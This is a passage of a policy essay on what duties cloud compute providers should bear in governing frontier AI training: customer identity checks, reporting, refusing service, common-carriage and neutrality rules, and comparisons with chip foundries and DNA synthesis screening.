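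Relying on the provider because it is easy to find has a related danger. AI products come from a chain of companies, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that putting the whole burden on any one of them makes it liable for things it neither knows nor controls. Heim and colleagues avoid this by presenting their proposal as an addition to rules for AI developers. Providers would help enforce those rules, and developers would remain responsible for following them.

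### Four roles, from keeping records to refusing service

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects the customer's work from thieves and saboteurs, for example by preventing a criminal group from copying the model weights. The law already sets security requirements for data centers that hold health or defense data, and Heim and colleagues suggest similar ones for frontier AI. Security creates little conflict between the two companies because it protects the customer. The other roles involve watching or restricting the customer, and each is more demanding than the last.

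As a record keeper, a provider would store basic information about who used which machines and for how long. If a model later caused serious harm, investigators could use the records to trace it to its developer. The provider would mostly keep information it already collects, and would often release it only in response to a warrant or other legal demand.

A verifier checks whether the customer's statements are true. Suppose the law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it is training several small models instead of one large one. The provider would compare that statement with the customer's actual usage and report a mismatch to the government. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably recognize large-scale training without reading the customer's code, and they would allow spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring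 for the riskiest.

A provider acts as an enforcer by withholding computing. It might refuse to start a very large job until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also slow a job down, suspend it during an investigation, or close the account. Heim and colleagues accept that the US government would need new legal powers to require this, along with formal rules on when developers lose access and how they can appeal.

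The roles combine into a scale of possible duties:

| Duty | What the provider does | Who judges the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | stores details of usage | nobody, unless an investigation begins |
| Report | tells the government about very large training runs | the government |
| Verify | checks the customer's identity and statements | the provider, then the government |
| Withhold | waits for proof of notice or approval | the government, with the provider checking the proof |
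| Cut off | ends service | the government, or the provider under its own terms |

The harshest duty for the customer is not always the hardest for the provider to carry out. Cutting off an account named in a government order takes no judgment, as with the gambling rule for telephone lines. Verification takes a good deal of judgment, because the provider has to decide whether to believe a customer's explanation.

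Later proposals have mostly been restrictive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would let only developers who submit to oversight gather the computing power needed for frontier training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of ideas for a treaty, suggests that providers could refuse firms without a license. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), providers would log all use under verified identities and deny large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, and governments could use the same system to pause AI development. Enforcing a pause goes well beyond helping to catch rule-breakers, because providers would have to refuse customers who had broken no rule except the pause.

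All these roles work less well when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as they often are in frontier AI. Both then profit from fast progress. Heim and colleagues warn that the two have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

### The customer check

Egan and Heim would apply their scheme only above a threshold, measured in total operations. They suggested starting at roughly the total used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and having the government and industry review the figure regularly. A provider bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate a customer's total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time in use. It would watch for customers passing 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the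 check would lose access.

Suppose a customer's cluster matches the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,384 GPUs each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second. The cluster performs about 5.7 × 10^23 operations a day. If the threshold is the Biden order's 10^26 FLOP, the customer would pass the first warning level after 88 days, the second after 141, and the threshold after 177.

The result also depends on what the provider counts. Llama's final training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38% of the threshold, which would not have triggered even the first warning. But Egan and Heim note that experiments can bring a developer's total to between two and four times that of the training run. If the provider counted those experiments too, a project like Llama would have reached between 76% and 152% of the threshold.

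Egan and Heim expect that customers will rarely cross the threshold unexpectedly. Renting thousands of scarce chips usually means negotiating with a sales team, so the provider can run the check before signing the contract. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it.

The check itself resembles opening a company bank account. The provider would collect:

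- the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number;
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members;
- for key staff and the people who ultimately own or control the company, their full names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers;
- a general account of what the computing is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

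The provider would compare these details with government registries and watch for changes, such as a contract that suddenly grows or usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It would keep most of the information but send the government reports on customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, which might include being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, or having an unclear source of money. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. Providers would also share some information with each other, so that a customer could not stay below the threshold by splitting its work among them. Since providers are competitors, this sharing might break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on how to do it legally.

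#### Privacy and scope

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has judged KYC checks for cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules and other rules. Heim and colleagues reply that frontier customers are companies, and that laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This is only a partial answer, because Egan and Heim's list includes individuals' home addresses and birth dates. Still, the scheme would collect these from the owners and managers of a handful of firms, who have probably already given them to a bank.

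The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues more broadly against most KYC requirements in AI. Its main example is an AI company that must question business customers about their cybersecurity work. It argues that regulators would struggle to separate risky work from routine work, and that some innovators would avoid the field to escape scrutiny. A threshold measured in operations largely avoids the first problem, because the provider can count operations without deciding what kind of work is risky. Cato also objects that governments have turned to KYC without properly testing milder measures, such as heavier penalties and better-funded enforcement, and this objection applies to training clusters too.

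The scheme avoids some of these criticisms because it is narrow, but it could be broadened. Developers now use large amounts of computing to run models as well as to train them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) therefore proposes that cloud companies track and report very heavy use of finished models. It acknowledges that this is more intrusive, because the provider must learn something about what the computing is for. *Beyond Training* explains that the extension is difficult because checks on model use must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, while training checks involve long jobs run by large, identifiable customers.

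### Banks, airlines and telephone companies

Supporters of these proposals point out that governments already give private companies such roles. Airlines must keep security plans and passenger records, verify passengers' identities, and refuse boarding in specified cases, which covers all four of the proposed roles. Banks must identify their customers and the people who own or control corporate customers, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity. BIS also noted that similar requirements existed in other industries when it announced its 2024 proposal for cloud providers.

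Egan and Heim use the history of banking as both a model and a warning. The US Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce this between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers responded by breaking up payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, much as a developer might split a training run. Penalties are now far larger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks. A duty based on convenience normally works this way, with the firm penalized for its own failures.

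Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, but they expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would cover so few customers. Banks also have the advantage of looking for signs of crimes, such as money laundering, that most governments want to stop. Training a frontier model is normally legal, and some countries may want to attract the developers that others restrict.

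Heim and colleagues' third comparison is with communications companies, which some governments require to keep information about their customers' activities for a set period. But telephone companies are carriers, and although American ones must keep toll records for 18 months, this has not made them liable for what their customers say. A supporter of the carriage analogy could therefore accept a similar duty for compute providers without giving up the analogy. Much the same is true of stricter duties, since airlines are common carriers of passengers and still have to check identities and turn some people away.

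The proposals for record keeping and customer checks may be justified even if the carriage analogy holds. Their supporters only have to show that each duty would work and be worth its cost. They would need a different argument for making providers pay for the harm that customers' models cause, because a company isn't responsible for that harm just because it is useful to a regulator. That argument would have to rest on differences from carriage that bear on fault, such as the lasting model that a training run produces, or what the provider knew about it.

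## Two other views: carriage brings duties of its own, and the comparison settles nothing

Carriers must serve the public on equal terms, although both sides have so far treated them as having the lighter burden. Some writers want cloud companies to resemble carriers because of this duty. Others doubt that "common carrier" is a clear enough category to decide anything about rented computing.

### The public-utility view

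*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) compares cloud companies to the early American railroads. Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50% from the railroads, while farmers and small businesses paid full price. In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which required "reasonable and just" rates and banned discriminatory practices. Congress copied this approach for telephones and telegraphs in the Communications Act of 1934.

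Ramzanali describes similar conduct in the cloud market. He cites a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found the largest providers gave better prices to their business partners, especially AI developers they had invested in. One provider put a large AI partner's needs ahead of a startup's order for scarce chips. A customer that is treated badly can't easily leave, because moving to another provider means rewriting code, retraining staff and often paying a fee to take its data out.

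Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing to AI developers while also competing with them, which is a greater concern than their combined market share. They hold two-thirds of the cloud market, but the three largest US airlines hold a similar share of theirs, 63%, so concentration alone would not make a strong case. Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman discussed neutrality and separation rules for the cloud in a 2024 article that Ramzanali cites throughout.

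The public-utility writers want regulation to protect customers from providers, whereas Egan and Heim wanted KYC checks to protect the public from what a customer might build. The two aims are compatible in principle, and Ramzanali pursues both in one bill.

### What the sample bill would do

Ramzanali's blueprint ends with the text of a proposed federal law, the "Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act". It would cover companies of any size that sell infrastructure or platform services. He intends to exclude companies that build computers only for their own use, so Meta could keep training models in its own data centers.

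Section 102 contains the neutrality rule. A provider may not discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service, and those users include businesses that the provider owns or has invested in. The section also bans particular practices:

- volume discounts and free cloud credits;
- giving affiliated companies priority when supply is short;
- fees for moving data out;
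- using private information about customers' activity for any business purpose except running or improving the cloud service.

A provider must also publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

Section 101 would go further by barring cloud providers from owning or controlling a business that develops or sells AI models, or sharing directors or staff with one. Amazon, for instance, would have to give up either its cloud division or its AI products. The ban would take effect a year after the law passed. Cloud providers could still use AI to improve their own operations.

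The customer check is in section 203, which would order the Commerce Department to finalize, within 90 days, its 2024 proposal on checking foreign customers' identities. The section would delete the proposal's requirement to report large training runs, which some civil-society groups had criticized as impractical and unsupported by proven risks. Providers would have to find out who their foreign customers were, but not whether those customers were training large models.

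With that deletion, the duty to identify customers is easily compatible with the duty to treat them equally, and the provider doesn't have to judge anyone's project. Asking every foreign customer for the same documents favors none of them, and a customer who won't provide any is not in the same situation as one who will.

The neutrality rule is also narrower than a duty to serve everybody. It prohibits a provider from refusing one customer while accepting another just like it, so a provider that refused all work of a certain kind under a published policy would probably comply.

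### Judging a rival's training run

A duty to refuse dangerous customers would strain this arrangement further. Suppose a cloud company that sells its own language model rents 16,000 chips to a competing developer. Halfway through the training run, a former employee of the developer tells the cloud company that the model is being built to break into computer networks. The developer says it is building a tool to find and repair security flaws, and the cloud company can't tell from what it sees which account is true.

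If the law required the provider to stop serving a named customer on written notice from an agency, as it does with gambling lines, there would be no conflict, because the agency would have made the decision and section 302 of the sample bill leaves other laws in force. Carriers have long had a duty to serve only lawful uses.

A fixed condition is also manageable. If the law required proof that a developer had notified the government before its training run passed a certain size, a court could check whether the provider demanded that proof from everyone, including its own AI division.

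The provider faces a difficulty when it must decide for itself how dangerous the project is. Ramzanali describes his neutrality rule as protecting customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but the sample text of section 102 contains no such limit. Even if Congress added one, the provider would have to decide what was reasonable, and stopping the run would hurt one of its competitors.

A similar problem has come up with access to finished models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off Windsurf, a startup selling AI coding tools, in 2025. News reports had said that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, was close to buying Windsurf for about $3 billion, and an Anthropic executive said at the time that continuing to supply Windsurf could help OpenAI. Anthropic was also beginning to sell its own coding tool. *Net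 Neutrality for AI* proposes a neutrality rule for model developers, with exceptions such as unlawful activity and security risks. Anthropic openly gave a competitive reason, but under such a rule a company in its position would have an incentive to cite security instead.

The incentives can be written as an extension of the earlier inequality on refusing customers. As before, *p* is the chance of serious harm, *L* what the provider would have to pay for it, and *m* the provider's margin. Let *g* be what the provider gains from delaying a competitor. Section 301 of the bill would let an injured customer sue for three times its losses, so let *H* be those losses and *q* the chance that a court finds the refusal discriminatory. The provider gains by refusing when

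$$p \times L + g > m + q \times 3H$$

In a hypothetical case, the margin is $50 million and the penalty $500 million. A provider with no competing business and no fear of a lawsuit would refuse any customer whose risk was above 10%. If delaying the competitor is worth $40 million, the provider refuses at anything above 2%, so it would turn away a customer that was 97% likely to be harmless. Now add a 20% chance of paying triple damages on a $100 million loss. That is an expected cost of $60 million, and it raises the cutoff to 14%. The provider would then keep serving a customer with a 12% risk, although a neutral provider would have refused. (Stronger evidence of danger would also reduce the chance of losing the lawsuit, so the real cutoff would be less extreme.)

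The two penalties produce the right decision only by luck. Separating the cloud and AI businesses deals with the cause more directly, because a cloud company with no AI business gains nothing from delaying a developer. But if the triple damages remained, the cutoff would rise to 22%, so a law requiring separation should also protect good-faith refusals.

Separation also has drawbacks. Yoo points to considerable evidence that consumers often benefit when one company owns several stages of production. Ramzanali replies that some investors expect the separate companies to be worth more than the combined ones, partly because some customers hesitate to buy computing from a competitor. That would benefit shareholders, but it doesn't show that customers would get better or cheaper computing.

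Without separation, somebody other than the provider would have to settle disputed refusals. Nie and colleagues would give state utility commissions oversight of the cloud. They object to private companies making such decisions alone, and cite Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon said Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. A commission could review a decision like that afterward, but a training run may finish before a hearing ends. The provider would therefore need the power to suspend a job briefly, and the customer would need a quick appeal. On those terms, a provider can have both a duty to serve and a duty to refuse, though its judgment of risk should not be final when it competes with the customer.

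### Where carriage regulation works

Yoo objects to the public-utility view on practical grounds. He draws on the history of telecommunications and other regulated industries to derive five conditions under which common-carriage rules work best. He writes mainly about broadband internet access but also offers the conditions as a way to judge cloud regulation. A standard rented server meets some of them, but a training cluster built for one developer meets hardly any.

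| Condition | Standard rented server | Custom training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The product is a commodity | largely met | not met: the parties negotiate the design and terms |
| Its connections to other products are simple | partly met: common standards exist, but providers' systems differ | not met: networking, storage and repairs all affect the job |
| The technology is stable and uniform | partly met | not met: the large providers design different AI chips |
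| The network is fully built | not met | not met |
| Demand for each firm's product is stable | doubtful | not met: one customer can take much of the capacity |

The commodity condition matters because equal treatment means charging the same price for the same thing. If two customers rent servers of the same listed type, a regulator can compare their bills. Nie and colleagues argue that computing is easy to measure and meter, which is largely true of these servers. But a training cluster also has a particular network, storage system and repair service, and two clusters with the same number of chips may perform very differently. In a 1993 telephone case that Yoo discusses, a federal appeals court accepted that a package negotiated around one large customer's needs was a different product from the standard one. By that reasoning, a developer with a custom cluster might have no "similarly situated"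 customer to compare itself with.

When a connection is complicated, a reluctant provider can treat a customer badly in many ways without charging it more. After the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made AT&T connect competing long-distance companies to its local network, those companies complained that AT&T was slow to set up lines and that their customers had to dial extra digits. A compute provider could delay repairs. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults interrupted Meta's Llama training about 327 times in the 54 days it documented. If Meta had had no spare machines and each repair had taken an hour longer, training would have taken almost two weeks longer. The customer would have trouble proving that any one delay was deliberate.

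Yoo's condition about building out the network concerns investment. If competitors can demand access to whatever succeeds, the company that takes the risk bears all the losses from its failures but has to share the gains from its successes. AI accounts for about 75% of the growth in data centers, by Ramzanali's figure, so this market is still being built. But the objection applies more to a company that builds clusters for its own models and would have to admit competitors than to one that builds them to rent out and wants customers anyway.

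Price is another weakness. Yoo argues that an equal-treatment rule does little without some control over price. Suppose a cloud company raises its charge for a large training run by $100 million, both for its own AI division and for a competitor. The parent company loses nothing, because its division's extra payment comes back as cloud revenue, but the competitor is $100 million worse off. The sample bill sets no maximum price, so without separation a provider could raise a competitor's costs this way while treating everyone equally.

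Publishing prices might also help providers more than their customers. Companies find it easier to keep prices high together when products are standard, prices are visible and secret discounts are impossible. The bill would ban volume discounts and require public prices in a market that is already concentrated. Ramzanali wants to end private deals that favor partners and lock customers in, but the same ban would stop a large developer from bargaining for a lower price.

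These points suggest that general neutrality rules suit ordinary servers much better than frontier training clusters. Narrower prohibitions could still work for clusters. For example, a regulator can see that a provider moved its partner ahead of an earlier customer in the queue for chips without deciding whether two clusters are the same product.

### Whether there is a category at all

The definition of a common carrier is in dispute. Yoo finds a problem with each of the usual definitions. The Supreme Court gave up on the idea of businesses "affected with the public interest" because it could not define the phrase. Monopoly doesn't explain why the law treated inns, taxis and trucking companies as carriers. If a carrier is a company that offers to serve everyone, a company can avoid being one by announcing that it doesn't. A historical link to transport and communications doesn't show whether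 the law should stop there or extend further.

Reid argues that people who invoke common carriage conflate three questions: which companies are carriers, what rules apply to them, and what the First Amendment's protection of speech allows. His main example is a pair of laws from Texas and Florida limiting how social media companies can remove users' posts. In the Texas case, a federal appeals judge reasoned that the history of common carriage supported the law. In the Florida case, another appeals court held that the platforms weren't common carriers, because they make editorial judgments about what to publish. Reid was writing before the Supreme Court ruled on the laws. He thought the argument over the label distracted judges from the harder question of how far government should control the platforms' decisions.

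Separating his questions also clarifies the debate about compute providers. Supporters of the carriage analogy want providers to have a carrier's limited liability, while public-utility writers want them to have its duty of equal treatment. Both can call a provider "like a carrier" and still disagree about which rules should apply. Congress could adopt either rule or both, but would have to defend each on its merits. The speech question is probably easier for compute providers than for social media, since a company that rents out chips doesn't normally select or display what its customers say. It could become harder if the government told providers to refuse training runs because of the opinions a model might express.

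#### The reply to the sceptics

A defender of analogies can accept much of this and answer that courts and agencies will use them anyway. The label affects who must justify a change. If people start by regarding a compute provider as a carrier, anyone who wants it to inspect or refuse customers must explain why it should do more than a telephone company. A provider regarded at first as an ordinary supplier must itself explain why it deserves special protection.

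The label also determines which precedents a judge consults, and sometimes who wins. In 2010 the FCC barred broadband companies from blocking lawful content or discriminating unreasonably among internet traffic. A federal appeals court struck down those rules in 2014 because the FCC had classified broadband as an information service and so could not impose a carrier's duties on it. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted broadly similar rules, which the same court upheld. Broadband's legal category changed far more than the service itself. The FCC reversed the classification in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and another appeals court rejected that change in 2025.

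This history supports both the reply and Reid, since it shows that a classification can decide a case but may reveal little about whether the rules are wise. The label matters most when an existing statute attaches powers to it, and less when Congress writes a new law and can specify the duties directly. Ramzanali's sample bill, for example, imposes a duty of equal treatment on cloud providers without declaring them common carriers.

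## Whether changing the input and leaving a lasting product makes the difference

The FCC's categories for broadband come from an older attempt to distinguish carrying information from processing it. Opponents of the carriage analogy make a similar distinction when they object that a training run, unlike a call, makes something new.

This objection combines three claims: computing changes its input, it leaves a lasting product that people can copy, and that product is dual-use, meaning it has both ordinary and seriously harmful uses. Each claim is also true of things that cause little alarm. Payroll software changes its input, a photocopier leaves a lasting product, and people can use a telephone for everyday calls or to plan a murder. Anyone making the objection therefore has to show that these features matter more when the product is a trained model.

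### Carrying and computing in communications law

By the 1960s telephone companies were using computers in their networks, and computer firms were selling services over telephone lines. In November 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry with a notice, quoted in the online History of Computer Communications, asking when data processing, message switching and combinations of the two should be regulated. Samet, writing during the inquiry, described a possible merger between the regulated communications industry and a "previously unregulated" data processing industry.

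The FCC held three Computer Inquiries. In the first, which ended in 1971, it tried to sort computers into two categories. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, explains that computers running the network counted as "pure communications", and computers that people interacted with at the end of a line counted as "pure data processing". Some services did both. A brokerage firm's system, for example, might pass orders between offices and update each client's account. The FCC had to judge these hybrids case by case, and according to an account quoted by The IT Law Wiki, new technology made the rules nearly obsolete as they took effect.

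In Computer II (1980), the FCC classified services instead of machines. A basic service was plain transmission, such as an ordinary telephone call. An enhanced service was anything offered over the network beyond that, and the FCC placed it outside Title II of the Communications Act, which sets out carriers' duties. Computer III (1986) kept this division but changed the conditions on which telephone companies could sell enhanced services. The FCC still had to decide awkward cases, such as a network that converted data from one technical format to another.

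Congress adopted the same division in 1996. "Telecommunications service" corresponds to basic service, and "information service" to enhanced service. An information service can involve storing or retrieving information as well as processing it.

A service never strictly had to change its input to count as computing. The FCC wrote in Computer II that the content in an enhanced service "need not be changed", because the customer might just be looking something up in stored records. A library catalog that people searched by telephone line counted as computing, even though every entry reached them exactly as the librarian had typed it.

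In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the 1996 definitions in *In re MCP No. 185* and held that broadband companies offer only an information service. The judges relied on the statute's phrase "offering of a capability". They reasoned that a company doesn't have to process or retrieve anything itself as long as it enables its customers to do so, as broadband does when customers retrieve films from Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that a telephone company would then offer an information service too, since a caller can get information from a friend. The court answered that a telephone company only transmits what the speaker creates and gives no access to stored data.

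Rented computing fits the definition of an information service much more easily than broadband does. The Sixth Circuit quoted an FCC list of information-service activities that included cloud computing and machine learning, and said everyone agreed with that part of the classification. The case wasn't about compute providers, but a cluster that customers reach over the internet would probably count as an information service.

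In communications law, companies classed as computing rather than carriage have had fewer duties, because Title II's duties don't apply to them. This is awkward for opponents of the carriage analogy, who want to show that computing differs from carriage so that compute providers will have more duties.

When the FCC drew the distinction, it was deciding how far to extend Title II, which protects customers who depend on a carrier, to a computing industry that had grown up without it. It was not considering how dangerous the results of a computation might be. Public Knowledge, a consumer group critical of how the distinction turned out, argues that it originally rested on the assumption that regulated transmission would always be available underneath computing services. A customer who disliked one computer company would then be able to reach another over the same telephone line.

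So the lighter regulation of information services does not mean they have been found harmless. The lighter regulation restricts only one agency's use of one statute. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) notes that the FCC will generally have no direct role over broadband unless Congress acts, and Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* adds that state net neutrality laws remain in effect.

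The classification weakens one defense that carriers have. A telegraph company may transmit some messages that it knows are false and defamatory because the law obliges it to send them. A compute provider that is free to refuse a customer can't say that the law forced it to help.

### Who makes the change

Supporters of the carriage analogy reply that the customer, not the provider, changes the data. Under IaaS, the customer's program directs every step of the training run, and the provider's chips carry out its instructions. Similarly, when a caterer rents a commercial kitchen, the caterer turns the ingredients into a meal, even though the landlord supplies the ovens and gas.

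This reply fails as an argument about the FCC's categories, because a company can offer an information service without doing any processing itself, but it works much better as an argument about fault. When we blame someone for altering a message, he has usually put something of his own into it, as a newspaper editor does when he shortens a letter so that it accuses an innocent man. A chip that multiplies two numbers on a customer's instructions adds nothing that the provider chose.

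The reply is weaker for a managed platform. It is weaker still if the provider supplies a finished model for the customer to modify, because much of the new model's ability then comes from the provider's earlier work. The provider would then share responsibility for the change because of what it contributed, not merely because the change happened on its premises.

Changing the input also has little to do with danger. Suppose two customers each rent 2,000 chips for a month. One trains a model to forecast the weather, and the other trains one to find weaknesses in banks' computer systems. Both transform their data completely, and the provider does the same amount of work for both. If the second customer worries us more, it must be because of what its model can do.

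The change does matter in one indirect way, which is that it makes reading the input a less reliable precaution for a compute provider than for a telegraph clerk. A clerk who read a telegram would know exactly what the recipient would get, but a provider who read all of a developer's training data would still not know exactly what the finished model could do, because its abilities depend on the training as well as the data. Reading the input also means a loss of privacy.

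### A lasting model and a harmful message

Carrying communications can also leave a lasting product. If an email company delivers a working recipe for a poison, the recipient can save it and send it to others, and it may still be in circulation ten years later. If leaving a lasting product were enough to make the provider of a training cluster responsible, it would make the email company responsible too.

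The recipe also covers only one poison, and it gives no further help to a reader who can't find an ingredient or makes a mistake. A capable model might suggest a substitute, explain what went wrong, or answer a question nobody had thought to write down. It can also be useful for thousands of harmless tasks, so many more people have a reason to keep a copy.

Another difference is that the recipe existed before the email company carried it, while the model did not exist until the training run produced it. A compute provider may therefore help to create something dangerous, whereas a carrier only helps to spread it. This is the strongest part of the claim about a lasting product, and it doesn't depend on how long the model lasts.

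Copying increases the risk after training. Let *u* be the chance that any one holder of a model will use it for a serious attack, and let *n* be the number of people who hold it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

$$1 - (1-u)^n$$

Suppose that, on average, one in 10,000 holders of a model would use it for an attack. If only the developer has the model, the chance of an attack is 0.01%. If 10,000 people download it, the chance is about 63%. The provider does the same work in both cases. Most of the increase comes from the developer's decision to publish the model, possibly long after it stopped renting the cluster.

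#### The product or its later use

People who think responsibility lies with the later user can point out that the same file might help a hospital and a swindler. The provider did the same thing for both, so it seems odd for its responsibility to depend on who obtained the file. The swindler's choice to commit fraud also comes between the provider and the victim.

People who think that responsibility follows the product can reply that some misuse is predictable, and that a criminal's free choice doesn't excuse a supplier who had good reason to expect it. If a developer announces that it will publish a model that reliably helps beginners make biological weapons, its supplier has good reason to expect that someone will use the model that way.

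Asking what the provider had reason to expect at the time can reconcile the two views. American courts have often held a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous flaw in its own design, even years after the sale. They have generally been more lenient when the manufacturer followed a buyer's design, unless the danger was so obvious that a competent manufacturer would have refused the job. A provider that rents out bare machines has even less to do with the design, because the customer doesn't normally show it one. But if the customer revealed a plainly dangerous project, the provider would be in much the same position as a manufacturer given plainly dangerous drawings.

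The fact that a model lasts matters more for the timing of precautions than for blame. A telephone company that learns of a fraud can disconnect the swindler and prevent his next call. A compute provider that learns of a fraud after the customer has downloaded the model can close the account, but the swindler keeps the model. A provider's checks can prevent the model from being created only if they happen before or during the training run. This is a good reason to consider early checks, but it doesn't show that a provider was at fault for failing to foresee a use that nobody foresaw.

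The dual-use claim has opposite effects in two parts of the law. In secondary liability cases, a product's lawful uses usually protect the seller, as they protected Sony when it sold video recorders. In export control, a product's harmful uses are a reason to check the buyer. These positions are consistent because a sale can be innocent even when the worst possible use is serious enough to justify a modest check on every large buyer.

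### Other makers who follow a customer's design

Chip foundries, DNA synthesis companies and printers also make lasting products from designs that customers send them. Some have had to check their customers or orders for years without anyone treating them as the designers.

#### Chip foundries

A foundry manufactures chips that another company has designed. US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other places, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that a foundry's customers could evade them by misdescribing a design. For example, a shell company might order an advanced chip, describe it as an ordinary one, and send the finished product to a restricted buyer.

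The foundry often couldn't tell how powerful a chip would be. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a contract might forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and that even with the file, the chip's power can be hard to work out. A compute provider that holds a customer's program but isn't allowed to read it is in a very close position.

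BIS did not order foundries to read the designs. It issued a rule in January 2025 that relies on facts the foundry can verify, such as the manufacturing process and the approximate number of transistors. Under the rule as issued, BIS presumes that a logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The presumption can be overcome in several ways:

- The designer is on an approved list, which started with 33 companies such as Apple and Nvidia, or meets temporary criteria that include giving information to the foundry for its reports to BIS.
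- The foundry packages the chip itself outside the restricted countries and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

(From 2027, the rule allows somewhat higher counts for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.)

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each piece of silicon by the number its process fits into a square millimeter. If the process fits 100 million and a customer orders pieces of 250 square millimeters, each piece has about 25 billion transistors, which is below the limit. But if another company later puts two of them into one package, the product has about 50 billion, so it matters who does the packaging.

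Foundries must also vet designers that meet only the temporary criteria and report on them every quarter. Warning signs include a freight company listed as the final destination and a customer who seems to be paying too much. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries partly because only a few can make such chips, so a few companies can help verify far more designers. Egan and Heim gave a similar reason for regulating compute providers.

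Much of this applies to rented computing. A regulator could presume that any job above a certain size was frontier training unless the provider had vetted the customer or had good evidence that the job was something else. The provider could measure the job's size by counting chips and hours, without inspecting the program. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the amount of computation in a training run is a much rougher guide to what the model can do. A chip's transistor count is a fairly direct indication of its power, which is what the export rules restrict.

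The foundry also runs its own production line. An IaaS provider lets the customer run the machines, so the provider knows less about each step. But it can still switch the machines off, whereas a foundry loses control of a chip after delivering it.

#### DNA synthesis companies

A DNA synthesis company receives a sequence as text and makes the physical molecule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how the company usually compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. An order containing text copied from the published smallpox genome could set off an alarm before the company made anything.

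For years this screening was mostly voluntary in the United States. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding under Executive Order 14110. A 2025 order revoked those requirements and left it uncertain what would come next.

The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

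- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA or RNA sequence, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

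The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would fill that gap. One, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that British ministers are considering a legal requirement but have so far only issued guidance. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

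*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a report from the journal *Science* in which Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a terrorist could evade screening by ordering many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and joining them. A developer could split a training job for the same reason. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do all the work in time.

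A DNA company has a great advantage over a compute provider because it can read the order and compare it with lists of known dangers. Those lists are less useful for newly designed sequences. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a shift toward catching sequences by what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. That test is harder, and it is closer to the one a compute provider would face, since a training program doesn't list the abilities its model will have.

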